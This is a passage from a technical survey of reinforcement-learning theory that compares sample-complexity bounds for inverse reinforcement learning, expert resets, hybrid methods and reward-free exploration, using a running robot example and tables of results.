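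This conclusion is too generous. The factor e^(−N) is 1/22,000 at ten demonstrations, however many models there are. With σ² = 0.1, log|P| = 30 and ε = 0.005, the expression falls below one episode after about 15 demonstrations. Yet the same theorem requires at least about σ²/ε² demonstrations, which is 4,000 here before constants. The bound therefore gives almost no information about how much a learner with enough demonstrations to succeed must interact. Another term in the theorem shrinks more slowly as N grows, but it also shrinks as ε does, so it can't establish a rate of 1/ε².

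*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs two-step problems in which a learner without interaction needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even if it knows that the expert's action-value function is one of two candidates. This shows how much a lack of interaction can hurt such a learner, but not how many episodes of interaction would be enough to help it.

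Neither these results nor the lower bound for reward-free exploration shows that apprenticeship learning needs the factor S² in small environments. The lower bound relies on Jin and colleagues' tree of corridors, which is easy for an apprentice because a single demonstration from a deterministic expert shows which end to go to and which action to take there.

A proof that apprenticeship learners need interaction that scales with S² would have to assume enough demonstrations for them to succeed but too few for cloning alone. For the robot, that means somewhere between about 1,265 demonstrations, where MB-TAIL needs 6.4 million episodes, and 4,000, where cloning needs no episodes. How quickly the necessary interaction falls between those two points is unknown.

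## Can a reward learner explore only where the expert's choices leave doubt?

An apprentice can often ignore the parts of an environment that its expert avoids. A learner that wants to recover the expert's reward can ignore less, because the meaning of a choice depends on the alternatives. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) illustrates this with an agent at a crossroads, where four paths lead to different objects, including a carrot and a treasure. The expert recommends the path to the carrot. The expert may like the carrot best, or may prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach.

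Suppose the carrot path succeeds 90% of the time and the treasure path succeeds with probability q. If the carrot is worth c and the treasure t, the carrot path is at least as good as the treasure path when 0.9c ≥ qt. If q is 90%, an expert who recommends the carrot path must value the carrot at least as much as the treasure. If q is 30%, the treasure could be worth up to three times as much as the carrot. The agent can learn q only by trying the treasure path, which the expert never takes.

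An imitator does not need to know q. It only has to reach the carrot as often as the expert does, and it can do that by copying the recommendations. Knowing the other paths helps it mainly when its recordings have gaps, as in the Reset Cliff simulations.

### From doubt about the reward to a place to explore

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, chooses its own actions and receives an action recommended by the expert in every state it reaches. The transitions are the same at every step, but the reward and the recommendations may change.

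A recovered reward can be wrong because the learner has misjudged where an action leads or whether the expert would take it. AceIRL covers both errors with one bound. If the learner has taken action a in state s at step h on n occasions, and m steps remain including this one, the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is

C(s, a, h) = m · min{ 1, 2·√(2ℓ/n) }, with ℓ = log(24·SAH·n²/δ).

An error in the reward matters only if it changes how well a policy performs, so the learner adds up the bounds along the paths a policy might take. It uses the same backward calculation as RF-UCRL, with C as the error added at each step. This again gives a bound E for every state, action and step.

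The simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, picks the action with the largest E, as RF-UCRL does, but stops only when the largest E in the initial state is at most ε/4, rather than ε/2. The threshold is stricter because the learner can be wrong about both the transitions and the reward when it evaluates the true best policy and its own.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. E depends only on visit counts and the learned model, not on the expert's recommendations. The greedy version therefore explores as if there were no expert and collects the recommendations along the way.

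### Using the expert to narrow the search

The full version of AceIRL tries to explore only where it could affect the choice of a good policy. It works in batches of N episodes:

1. It uses any existing inverse reinforcement learning method to pick one reward that fits the data so far.
2. It lists the policies that may still be optimal. These are the ones whose value under that reward, in the learned model, is within 10u of the best, where u is the current bound on the uncertainty.
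3. It chooses the exploration policy that should leave the listed policies with the least uncertainty after the next batch.
4. It runs this policy for N episodes, updates its estimates and computes a new u, which is the largest total of C along any listed policy. It stops when u is at most ε/4.

At the start, u is H/10, so the list contains every policy. As u falls, clearly inferior policies drop off the list, and the learner stops using episodes to refine its estimates of their values.

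Looking ahead to the end of the batch matters because the greedy rule follows one policy until the next update. Suppose two paths have 50 visits each and the next batch has 100 episodes. If the greedy rule sends the whole batch down one path, the other still has 50 visits, and the larger of the two bounds doesn't shrink. Splitting the batch evenly gives each path 100 visits and reduces both bounds by about 30%.

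Step 3 chooses an exploration policy to minimise the largest total uncertainty along any listed policy. The learner can turn this into a single convex minimisation by describing both policies by their occupancies. The total uncertainty along a listed policy is linear in that policy's occupancy, and so is the condition for being on the list. The inner maximum is therefore a linear programme, and duality turns it into a minimum that the learner can merge with the outer one. The merged problem is convex because the expected visit counts are linear in the exploration policy's occupancy and 1/√n is a convex function of n. Its solution is an occupancy, which the learner converts to a policy.

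This focus has a drawback in the four-path example. Suppose the method in step 1 picks a reward of 1 for the carrot and 0 for everything else. The treasure path is then worth nothing, so policies that follow it soon leave the list. The learner stops measuring q, even though q determines how much the expert might value the treasure.

### What the two bounds say about cost

Lindner and colleagues give two bounds for AceIRL and take the smaller. They count single steps. In episodes, the worst-case bound is

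H⁴SA/ε²,

which is 3.2 million for the robot in the running example. This matches their bound for a learner that can sample any state and action freely, and the greedy version already achieves it.

The second bound depends on the suboptimality gap g, the smallest amount that the expert would lose by choosing a worse action once. It is about

H³SA·(u′/ε)²/g²

episodes, where u′ is the uncertainty just before the last batch. With small batches, u′ is close to ε/4, so ε cancels out. If every departure from the expert's advice costs the robot at least 1, the bound is about 80,000 episodes, omitting constants. At ε = 0.05, it would still be 80,000, while the worst-case bound would rise to 320 million. The second bound is thus much smaller when mistakes are expensive compared with the accuracy required. If one wrong move costs only 0.05, it rises to 32 million, and at ε = 0.5 the worst-case bound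 is better.

The theorem as printed never gives this saving, because it takes the minimum gap over all actions. The expert's own actions have a gap of zero, so the second bound is infinite. The obvious fix is to leave those actions out of the minimum, but the proof would then need a separate argument for them, since it uses the gap to control the uncertainty about every action on a policy's path.

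Even with that repair, few environments would qualify, because the minimum is taken over every state and step. In Reset Cliff, a wrong move in a good state loses a lot of reward, but all actions in the bad state are equally useless, so the gap there is zero. The gap also depends on a feasible reward close to the one picked in step 1, and if that reward is nearly zero everywhere, so are its gaps. Metelli and colleagues note this dependence on how the learner selects a reward, and leave open the question of what should replace the gap when no reward is given.

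### Where the factor of S went

The worst-case bound of 3.2 million episodes is suspiciously low. RF-UCRL explores in nearly the same way as the greedy version, but its bound is 64 million, which is larger by a factor equal to the number of rooms.

The difference comes from the confidence terms. RF-UCRL's β grows in proportion to S, while AceIRL's ℓ contains S only inside a logarithm. Lindner and colleagues derive ℓ from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error in an average of numbers fixed before the data arrive. They then apply the result to all policies and rewards at once, including rewards recovered from the same data.

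That step cannot be right in general, because it would imply that the greedy version can predict the value of every policy under every reward after about H⁴SA/ε² episodes. When S is much larger than H², this is less than the H²S²A/ε² episodes that Jin and colleagues proved necessary for reward-free exploration. Zhao and colleagues also trace the missing factor of S to the proof and correct the rate to H⁴S²A/ε², plus a smaller term for experts that randomise. For the robot, this is 64 million episodes, the same as for RF-UCRL, so the worst-case bound no longer shows any benefit from asking the expert.

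Metelli and colleagues instead attribute the difference to an easier goal, accuracy for one reference reward. This fairly describes what the proof supports, but AceIRL's written criterion covers every feasible reward.

Another step in the proof has the same weakness. Lindner and colleagues state that any true feasible reward differs from any recovered one by at most C. But a reward of 0 everywhere and a reward of 1 everywhere both make every expert optimal, and they differ by 1 however much data the learner has. Their error propagation theorem supports only the weaker claim that each true reward has some recovered reward close to it. The list of plausible policies relies on the stronger claim, because the learner builds it from a single recovered reward. The list may therefore omit a policy that is optimal under a quite different feasible reward.

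### A criterion that wrong rewards can pass

The proof explains why the factor S is missing from the bound, but it doesn't follow that AceIRL's criterion requires this factor. The criterion has two parts:

- For every true feasible reward, some recovered reward must lead to policies that lose at most ε under the true one.
- For every recovered reward, there must be some true feasible reward under which the policies it leads to lose at most ε.

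In both parts, the learner plans in its own model using the recovered reward, and the comparison takes place in the real environment from the start state, after any first action. Lindner and colleagues compare the first part to recall and the second to precision, because the second is supposed to keep the recovered set from being too large.

The second part can't do this, because the zero reward is always feasible and every policy is optimal under it. If the learner knows what the expert would do, it can easily meet the first part with a single recovered reward that gives 1 for each action the expert might take and 0 for all others. The optimal policies for this reward choose only expert actions, whatever the model predicts about their consequences, so they are also optimal under every true feasible reward. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument.

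A learner with a deterministic expert could therefore meet the criterion by cloning. It could try each of the robot's four possible first moves in 4,000 episodes, for a total of 16,000, and follow the expert's recommendations after that move. By the earlier analysis of cloning, this is enough to keep the expected loss within 0.5. AceIRL's stated bound is 200 times larger, and cloning needs neither its S² factor nor its 1/ε² factor. The lower bounds that contain S² apply to the harder task of learning the rewards accurately.

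In the four-path example, suppose the treasure path succeeds 30% of the time but the learner estimates 10%. If the reward is 0.2 for the carrot and 1 for the treasure, the learner's model values the carrot path at 0.18 and the treasure path at 0.1, so the reward appears to explain the expert's recommendation. But the treasure path is actually worth 0.3, so an expert with this reward would have recommended it. The learner has accepted a reward that is not feasible, yet the error is zero under the criterion because planning with the same wrong model still leads to the carrot. A robot given this reward and an accurate model would go for the treasure.

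Zhao and colleagues give a more extreme case where every action leads to state 1 in the real environment and to state 2 in the model. They build a true and a recovered reward from the same U and L. U is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, and L is zero. Over ten steps starting in state 1, the true reward adds up to 1 and the recovered reward to 10, but AceIRL's criterion still gives an error of zero. Zhao and colleagues also show that their own algorithm, which must estimate such values accurately, meets AceIRL's criterion at the same H⁴S²A/ε² rate.

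The case for AceIRL's criterion is that it measures the performance of the learner's final policy. Lindner and colleagues say they want to find a reward that leads to performance close to the expert's in the same environment. For that purpose, an error in the reward is harmless if an error in the estimated transitions cancels it. They also call the criterion stronger than an earlier one for transferring rewards to a fully known environment, because their learner has to plan with estimated transitions. But it is weaker in one respect, since a learner that plans with correct transitions has no transition error that could cancel an error in the reward.

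The recovered rewards can also fall outside the range allowed for the true ones. In an example by Metelli and colleagues with ten steps per episode, the true reward stays between −1 and 1, but rebuilding it with a badly wrong model gives values as large as 9. They fix this by scaling the rebuilt reward down, without changing which policies are optimal.

### What the simulations compare

Lindner and colleagues tested AceIRL on small environments with a deterministic expert. Four Paths has 41 states, one in the center and ten along each of the four paths, and 20-step episodes. Moves in each direction fail with a probability drawn between 0 and 30%, and a failed move takes the agent the opposite way. The end of one path gives a reward of 1. Double Chain is the 31-state chain from Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations of RF-UCRL. The other environments have six to nine states and 10-step episodes.

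The comparison includes an agent that moves at random and one that can freely sample any state and action. The score is the loss of the learner's policy under the true reward, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies. The table shows the number of steps needed to bring this score below 0.4, averaged over 50 random seeds.

| Environment | Episodes per batch | Random | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL | Free sampling |
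|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
| Four Paths | 100 | 17,840 | 32,760 | 14,080 | 1,900 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 | 1,900 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
| Double Chain | 100 | 23,640 | 22,200 | 15,440 | 1,980 |
| Double Chain | 200 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 | 1,980 |
| Randomly generated | 1 | 22 | 23 | 21 | 22 |
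| Chain | 1 | 161 | 153 | 142 | 78 |
| Gridworld | 1 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 43 |

With batches of 50 episodes, full AceIRL needs about 40% fewer steps than random exploration on Four Paths and about 50% fewer on Double Chain. With batches of 200, most of this advantage disappears, and the remaining difference on Four Paths is smaller than the standard error of either method's result. Even at its best, AceIRL is five to six times slower than free sampling on these two environments, although both methods have the same worst-case bounds.

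The greedy version does worse than random exploration on Four Paths, but this is weak evidence about uncertainty-driven exploration in general. RF-UCRL updates its policy after every episode, while the greedy version had to follow each policy for at least 50 episodes. The constants may also be a problem. With the published formula, E would stay at its maximum for all four first moves throughout the experiment, even if the agent spent 2,600 episodes on a single path, so the greedy rule would have no basis for choosing between the paths. The published convex programme for the full version leaves out the cap on C, so it doesn't have this problem.

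It is hard to tell from these results how much the expert's choices help guide exploration. Unlike the greedy version, the full version plans for the whole batch and concentrates on plausible policies, and the experiments do not separate these two changes. The two versions perform almost equally well when the batch is a single episode, which is when planning ahead matters least. Those tests are also very easy. In the randomly generated environments, every method reaches the threshold after two or three episodes.

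A further test suggests that planning for the batch accounts for at least part of the gain. Lindner and colleagues applied the same idea to reward-free exploration on Double Chain, with no expert and with the reward revealed only after exploration. The resulting algorithm, Ace-RF, did significantly better than RF-UCRL with larger batches. A designer who can update the exploration policy only occasionally could therefore use AceIRL's batch planning in the first stage of the two-stage reduction, whether or not the expert is available then.

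## What changes if the learner can start from states the expert visited?

Most of the methods so far begin every episode at the start state. A robot has to spend seven steps getting to the kitchen before it can learn what happens there at step 8, and it may never arrive. With an expert reset, the episode begins in a state drawn from the demonstrations. If a recording shows the expert in the kitchen at step 8, the robot can start there with three steps left.

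In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) point out that many simulators, if not most, can start from any state, but it isn't clear how to do this in the real world. Someone could carry a small robot to the kitchen, but couldn't put a helicopter in mid-air, halfway through a maneuver and at the right speed.

A learner that can reset to states the expert visited has less freedom than one that can sample any state and action. Metelli and colleagues' lower bound for recovering the feasible reward set holds even for the freer learner, so expert resets can't improve the worst-case rate for that task, but they can help a learner that only needs a good policy.

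### A tree with a million final rooms

Swamy and colleagues use a tree-shaped environment to show how large the saving can be. In a version with the robot's numbers, every room has four doors, each door leads to a new room, and an episode lasts ten moves. There are 4¹⁰ final rooms, or just over a million. The expert always takes the leftmost door, and only the leftmost final room gives a reward.

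Suppose the learner knows this reward function only through trial and error and searches from the entrance. Each failed episode rules out one final room, so the search can take a million episodes. With expert resets, the learner can work backwards:

1. It starts in the expert's last room before the end, tries each of the four doors and remembers which one pays.
2. It starts one room earlier, tries each door and makes the remembered choice if it reaches the next room on the expert's path.
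3. It repeats this, one room earlier each time, until it reaches the entrance.

This takes 4 × 10 = 40 short runs. In general, the number of runs falls from about A^H to about HA.

The exponential saving is relative to two standard templates for inverse reinforcement learning. Both alternate between guessing a reward and searching from the start state for a policy that maximises it, and neither uses the demonstrations in the search. Swamy and colleagues' lower bound covers only these templates. Behavioural cloning solves the tree with one demonstration and no interaction, because the expert takes the same path every time.

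The lower bound is also consistent with reward-free exploration being polynomial in S, since S is exponential in H in the tree. With the tree's roughly 1.4 million rooms, RF-Express's rate of H³S²A/ε² gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes. Optimism-based exploration, which favors actions that might still turn out well, has the same difficulty. In the 20-room building, different routes lead back to the same rooms, so searching from the start doesn't take exponentially many episodes. Known-reward exploration takes about 320,000 episodes for each reward guess.

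### Working backwards without a reward

Swamy and colleagues' first algorithm, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), applies the backward search when the reward is unknown. At each step, it starts in expert states, takes a random action and then follows the policies it has already chosen for the later steps. It compares the results with what the expert's action achieves in the same states. It then picks the policy whose worst-case shortfall across the candidate rewards is smallest.

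Looking ahead in this way gives MMDP an advantage over cloning. Suppose a corridor has three lanes, the expert stays in the middle one, and the reward is 1 per step in either of the top two. The learner's policy for step 2 slips down a lane 5% of the time, and its later policies go straight. Cloning the expert's first move leaves the learner in the middle lane, where slipping reduces the expected reward by about 0.45 over the remaining nine steps. MMDP runs the later policies when choosing the first move, so it moves the learner up, and a slip then leads only to the middle lane, which still earns the reward. This works only if each candidate reward is the same in the top two lanes. Otherwise the learner might have reason to stay in the middle.

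The bound for MMDP is polynomial in H and A, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards. To keep the robot's imitation gap within 0.5, the bound is about 640 million partial episodes before multiplying by the logarithm. The definition of the error includes a division by H that the proof doesn't use, and using it would reduce the figure to 6.4 million. But if the robot may choose any policy and any reward, the logarithm grows with S and is about 80 here. Going by these bounds, expert resets save nothing over RF-Express in a building this small. They help when the number of states is much larger than the logarithm, as in a tree with one candidate policy per path and one candidate reward per final room. The bounds also assume that the learner knows exactly how often the expert visits each state, so they don't count demonstrations.

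MMDP learns a separate policy for every step, which is awkward when an episode has 1,000 steps. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) learns one policy instead. In each round, it starts from expert states at random steps, tries a random action, follows the previous round's policy to the end of the episode, and updates the policy using the results of all rounds so far.

### Early mistakes count for less in training

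Both algorithms can have an imitation gap of up to H² times their average training error, while standard methods that start every episode from the initial state have a gap of at most H times their own average training error.

Suppose one wrong move at the first step drops the robot into a shaft, where it stays for the rest of the episode. The learned policy makes that move 5% of the time and is perfect afterwards, so with H = 10 it loses 5% of 10, or 0.5. With expert resets, only a tenth of the training episodes begin at the first step, so the average training error is 0.5%, and multiplying it by H² gives the loss of 0.5. A learner that always started at the entrance would measure an error of 5% for the same policy, and multiplying by H would give the same loss. The resets make the policy's mistake easier to overlook, because they make the measured error ten times smaller without changing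 the loss.

Swamy and colleagues therefore propose FILTER, which resets the learner to a state from the expert's demonstrations with probability α and otherwise starts it normally. It is identical to NRMM at α = 1 and close to a standard method at α = 0. Its imitation gap is at most the smaller of the two bounds, but Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small.

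Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running tasks and two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. The walking and running tasks came with 25 demonstrations each, which would have been enough for cloning to match the expert, so they made the environment replace some of the learner's actions with random ones. Over ten runs per task, FILTER did better than both cloning and a strong standard method on four of the five tasks. An α of 0.5 worked better for walking and running, and an α of 1 worked better for the mazes, where finding the way is harder.

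The plots include only the interaction steps used to improve the policy. After every 5,000 of these steps, each interactive method also ran four complete episodes, of up to 1,000 steps each, to update its reward guess. FILTER needs these complete episodes because its training episodes may start partway through. The standard method could have reused its training data, but Swamy and colleagues made it run the extra episodes too so the two would be comparable.

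### When the learner cannot copy the expert

These guarantees assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The assumption fails if a person demonstrates a jump that a robot's motors are too weak to make, or reacts to something the robot's sensors can't detect. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning Without Compounding Errors* (Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that in such cases, without further assumptions, no efficient inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can learn a competitive policy in the worst case.

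*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, the 2025 follow-up by Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, gives the details using a lower bound by Jia and others. The hard environments have two actions, about 2^H states, where H is the number of steps, and up to 2^H candidate policies, none of which is the expert's. To find a policy within 1/4 of the best, any learner must either query the expert or sample the environment a number of times proportional to the number of candidates. With 30 steps, that can be about a billion. The bound holds even if the learner sees the true reward, can sample any state directly and can ask how much the expert would earn after any action, so being able to reset to the expert's states does not avoid it.

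In a small, fully enumerated environment, a policy can choose any action in any state, so the expert's policy is always a candidate and the result doesn't apply. The result also doesn't rule out algorithms that scale polynomially with the number of states, S, because the hard environments have exponentially many.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give an algorithm, STILE, for a learner that knows the transitions. It picks the candidate policy whose occupancy is closest to the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a shortage of demonstrations is not the obstacle either. But STILE has to compare every pair of candidates, which is impossible when the policies are neural networks.

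### A condition that makes local search enough

Both papers also give a positive result under a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Roughly, this means that for any reward, the learner can improve its behavior in the expert's states almost as much as it could if it had no limitations.

The completeness error, ε_Π, measures this. An action's advantage is how much more reward the learner would get by taking that action once and then returning to its current policy than by following that policy throughout. For a given current policy and candidate reward, we compare two averages over the expert's states: the advantage of the best possible action in each state, and the highest average advantage that any policy available to the learner can achieve. ε_Π is the largest difference between these averages over all policies the learner might currently have and all candidate rewards.

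Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' algorithm, GUITAR, works backwards from given starting states, much like MMDP. With unlimited demonstrations and expert resets, its imitation gap after n reward guesses is at most

H·ε_Π + H²·ε_search + H·√(log|R|/n),

where ε_search is the error in the policy search and |R| is the number of candidate rewards. More computation and interaction can reduce the last two terms, but not the first.

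The condition counts as satisfied if ε_Π stays below a constant as H grows, because the first term then grows in proportion to H instead of H². This requirement is weak because the imitation gap can't exceed H, so a constant of 1 guarantees nothing. For the robot, ε_Π must be at most 0.05 to keep the first term within 0.5.

Suppose the expert goes through a narrow gap at the first step, and the robot is too wide to follow. If the robot loses at most 0.5 by going around under every candidate reward, averaging over the expert's ten steps gives an ε_Π of 0.05. But if one candidate gives 1 for each step in a room that can only be reached through the gap, the robot could lose 9. Then ε_Π is 0.9, and the bound allows a shortfall of 9 out of 10. Whether the condition holds depends heavily on which rewards the designer allows. The condition also does not account for whether a policy can recover from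 its own mistakes, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge.

The expert's states beyond the gap are poor places to practice, because the robot will never reach them. GUITAR can instead start from states in recordings of a policy that the learner could follow. It was the only interactive method that learned to reach the goal in a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. But those recordings came from the best policy available to the learner, which a designer would rarely have in advance. In another test, the learner's simulated body had different limb lengths from the expert's. FILTER couldn't run, because putting the learner in the expert's poses would have meant deforming its body.

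### Mixing data instead of resetting

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a similar saving without resets in the real environment. They prove that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average over the sequence of reward guesses, rather than find the best policy for each one. Suppose a guess gives 0.5 for the expert's final room in the tree and 1 for some other final room. A standard learner searches the whole tree for the room with reward 1, and has to start again when the next guess assigns that reward to a different room.

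They offer two algorithms that aim for this:

- HyPE estimates the values of actions from a mixture of demonstrations and the learner's own episodes. The demonstrations show it good states before it can reach them.
- HyPER fits a model of the transitions to the same kind of mixture. It then uses expert resets inside the model, where they are always possible.

Like the two-stage reduction, HyPER plans with a learned model, but its model only has to be accurate where the expert and the learner's current policies go. However, HyPER has to keep collecting data as its policy changes. HyPE and HyPER both have worst-case bounds that grow with H², like NRMM's, and HyPE's bound also relies on strong assumptions about how well the learner can represent action values.

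On four simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations each, both methods reached the expert's performance sooner than the other methods tested, including FILTER. HyPER ran for only 150,000 steps, while the model-free methods ran for a million.

On the mazes, FILTER scored zero, as did the other existing interactive methods. Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's earlier success on these mazes also relied on training with expert data. HyPE scored above zero but below cloning, and beat cloning only with real resets added. HyPER beat cloning without real resets, and needed only about a tenth as much interaction to match cloning as HyPE with resets did.

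However, Ren and colleagues first trained HyPER's model on unusually broad recordings. They used a large sample of the maze data because smaller samples left parts of the maze almost uncovered. A few recordings of one route might not have been enough.

A related proposal, *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps the learner close to the expert's states with techniques for learning from fixed datasets.

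### Recovering from mistakes during the task

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) presents SAILOR, a later method that also learns from a mixture of expert and learner data but keeps using its learned model while it performs the task. A cloned policy proposes the next eight actions. SAILOR tries small corrections to them in the model, scores the predicted outcomes by how much they resemble the expert's, carries out the first action of the best plan, and then plans again. From time to time, it trains the cloned policy to imitate the corrected actions.

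Across 12 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects using camera images, SAILOR consistently beat policies cloned from the same demonstrations. Cloning still did worse with five to ten times as many demonstrations. This shows that interaction can replace a large number of demonstrations, but not that SAILOR explores better than other interactive methods, though in a separate comparison it needed much less interaction than a method that updates the policy directly without a model.

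Resets may also matter less when the learner starts with a good guess at the reward. CoPT-AIL uses no resets and gets its first policy and reward from cloning. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, it learned at least as fast as FILTER and HyPE on eight simulated control tasks, with only 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. But its policy and reward networks were four times as wide as theirs, which may account for some of the difference.

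## When is the reward-free stage worth its price?

If a robot must begin every episode at the start state, its designer can choose from four main methods. The table gives the amount of data each one needs in the running example, ignoring constants and logarithms, and whether a lower bound shows that some environment requires that much.

| Method | Demonstrations | Interaction episodes | Matching lower bound? |
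|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 4,000 | none | yes, for a learner that sees no other episodes |
| Two-stage method (MB-TAIL) | about 1,265 | about 6.4 million | only for demonstrations, and only in H and ε |
| Online apprenticeship learning | 8,000 | 64 million | no |
| Known-reward exploration | none, but someone must supply the reward | 320,000 | yes |

All these figures are upper bounds. Apart from the omitted factors, that much data is enough for any building of this size, but a particular building may need far less, as MB-TAIL's results on Reset Cliff suggest.

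One method's upper bound may be higher than another's only because its proof is looser. In the table, online apprenticeship learning needs more of both kinds of data than cloning, yet its deep-learning version did well with ten demonstrations per task. Xu and colleagues expect much better guarantees for environments with special structure, but leave the case of unknown transitions to future work. The formulas are most useful for seeing which way the decision shifts as the building grows or the robot has to be more accurate.

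### The price of a demonstration

The two-stage method needs fewer demonstrations than cloning by a factor of √H, or about 3.2 for the robot. It saves 2,735 demonstrations but adds about 6.4 million episodes, or 2,340 per demonstration saved. It is therefore worthwhile only if collecting one demonstration takes more resources than running 2,340 episodes.

If an episode takes one second in a simulator, the 2,340 episodes needed to save one demonstration take 39 minutes. Exploring first would make sense if each demonstration took an expert an hour, though the whole stage would run for 74 days on one machine. If an episode takes a minute on a physical robot, saving one demonstration requires 39 hours of robot time, and the whole stage lasts 12 years.

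In general, exploration uses H^(3/2)SA/((√H − 1)ε) episodes for each demonstration it saves, or roughly HSA/ε when episodes are long. It is worthwhile only if one demonstration is harder to obtain than that many episodes. This number is 100 times higher in a building with 2,000 rooms than in one with 20, and it also rises with the required accuracy. At ε = 0.05, exploration saves ten times as many demonstrations as at ε = 0.5, but it uses 23,400 episodes for each one.

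Sometimes a designer can't get more demonstrations at any price. With 2,000 demonstrations and no interaction, cloning guarantees a gap of at most about 1. A designer who needs a guarantee of 0.5 has to let the robot interact, whatever the exchange rate between interaction and demonstrations. With fewer than about 1,265 demonstrations, neither cloning nor the method that uses interaction guarantees 0.5.

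The saving also depends on allowing the expert's choice in a room to change from step to step. If the expert always makes the same choice in a given room, one recording of that room, at any step, is enough to copy the expert there. The clone can go wrong only in an episode that reaches a room missing from all N demonstrations, which happens with probability at most S/N. Its gap is at most HS/N, so 400 demonstrations are enough. This agrees with a 2024 bound by Foster and others that Li, Zhou and Zhang list for deterministic experts. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the bound depends on the horizon only through the number of policies the expert might have.

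The two-stage method gains less from such an expert. In Xu and colleagues' split estimate, the chance of an uncovered path falls from about SH/m to S/m, and the total error becomes H·√(S·(S/m)/m) = HS/m. Cloning has the same rate, so by these bounds the reward-free stage no longer reduces the number of demonstrations needed. It could still help in an environment like Reset Cliff, where the robot can recognise a wrong move by where it leads.

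### How many rewards justify one exploration

If designers can write the reward down, exploring with that known reward takes fewer samples than reward-free exploration and needs no expert. A reward-free stage can still be worthwhile if they will want the robot to do several tasks. One such stage takes as many samples as S known-reward runs, so in the robot's building it saves samples when more than about 20 rewards arrive one after another.

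Logarithms lower this number. With δ = 0.1, the condition in *Reward Compatibility* favours the reward-free stage from the sixth reward on.

A designer who can't guess how many rewards will come can have the robot explore separately for each of the first 20 and run the reward-free stage only if a 21st arrives. If no 21st reward arrives, the robot has used no more episodes than necessary. If one does, the robot uses 12.8 million episodes in total, twice as many as if it had run the reward-free stage at the start.

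If the designer can list the possible rewards beforehand, reward-agnostic exploration may need even fewer samples. The next table lists the samples each option needs as a multiple of those needed for one run with a known reward at the same accuracy, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Exploration | Cost in known-reward runs | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each of m rewards | m | m | m |
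| Once for a short list (Ridel and Cohen) | 1 + HSε | 101 | 3 |
| Once for every reward (RF-Express) | S | 20 | 20 |

At ε = 0.01, exploring once for the whole list of rewards takes the fewest samples of any option if the list has at least four rewards. At ε = 0.5, it never takes the fewest. In general, it takes fewer samples than full reward-free exploration only when ε is below roughly 1/H.

### When the order of events decides

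Sometimes a robot has to explore before anyone knows what its task will be. Ridel and Cohen mention that designers may write the reward after the data is collected, and that feedback may be costly or unavailable while the agent is acting. For example, a robot might have an office building to itself in August, before the staff who will demonstrate their tasks arrive in September. Guided exploration cannot start in August because there are no demonstrations yet to guide it.

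MB-TAIL can do most of its work in August, but it still has to run the clone for 8,000 episodes once the demonstrations arrive. If the building is no longer free, the robot could probably run the clone inside its learned model instead, since RF-Express limits the model's error in predicting whole episodes. Xu and colleagues do not analyse this variant.

Lazzati and colleagues describe a warehouse where different robots label objects, stock shelves and carry products. Designers can write rewards for some of these tasks, while others are easier for a person to demonstrate. The transitions are the same for all the robots, so designers can use one exploration stage for every task.

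Having several experts also reduces the number of episodes needed per demonstration saved. In the robot's building, the two-stage method saves 2,735 demonstrations for each expert. It needs 6.4 million episodes once, plus 8,000 for each expert's clone. The break-even point falls from 2,340 episodes per demonstration with one expert to about 240 with ten and 26 with 100.

Revising a reward has the same effect as adding one. Suppose a designer rewards the robot for clean floors, sees it lock people out of the kitchen, and changes the reward. After a reward-free stage, each revision requires only planning time. With known-reward exploration, it could require another 320,000 episodes, although old data may reduce that. The designer can't easily list the revisions in advance, because each one responds to something the robot did.

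This reuse assumes that the building and the robot stay the same. If someone moves a wall or replaces the robot's wheels, part of the model becomes wrong for every task, and the robot has to explore again before it has reused the model enough to justify the first stage.

### Exploring before asking for comparisons

A similar trade-off arises when people compare examples of the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. A person watches two recorded episodes and says which is better. In the usual model, the person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first episode's total reward minus the second's.

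Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, finish all interaction with the environment before they ask for any comparisons. Their algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward is linear in d known features and works as follows:

1. It learns a transition model by reward-free exploration.
2. In the model, it repeatedly picks the two policies whose average features differ most in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered.
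3. It runs each pair of policies and records two episodes.
4. A person compares the episodes in each pair, and the learner fits the reward that makes the answers most likely.
5. It plans for that reward in the model.

Zhan and colleagues call this reward-agnostic, but the recorded pairs can be used for any reward that is linear in the features, not just those on a short list. A second person with different preferences could therefore label the same recordings.

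Omitting the horizon and the bounds on the features and weights, REGIME needs about

- (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of episodes, and
- κ²d²/ε² comparisons.

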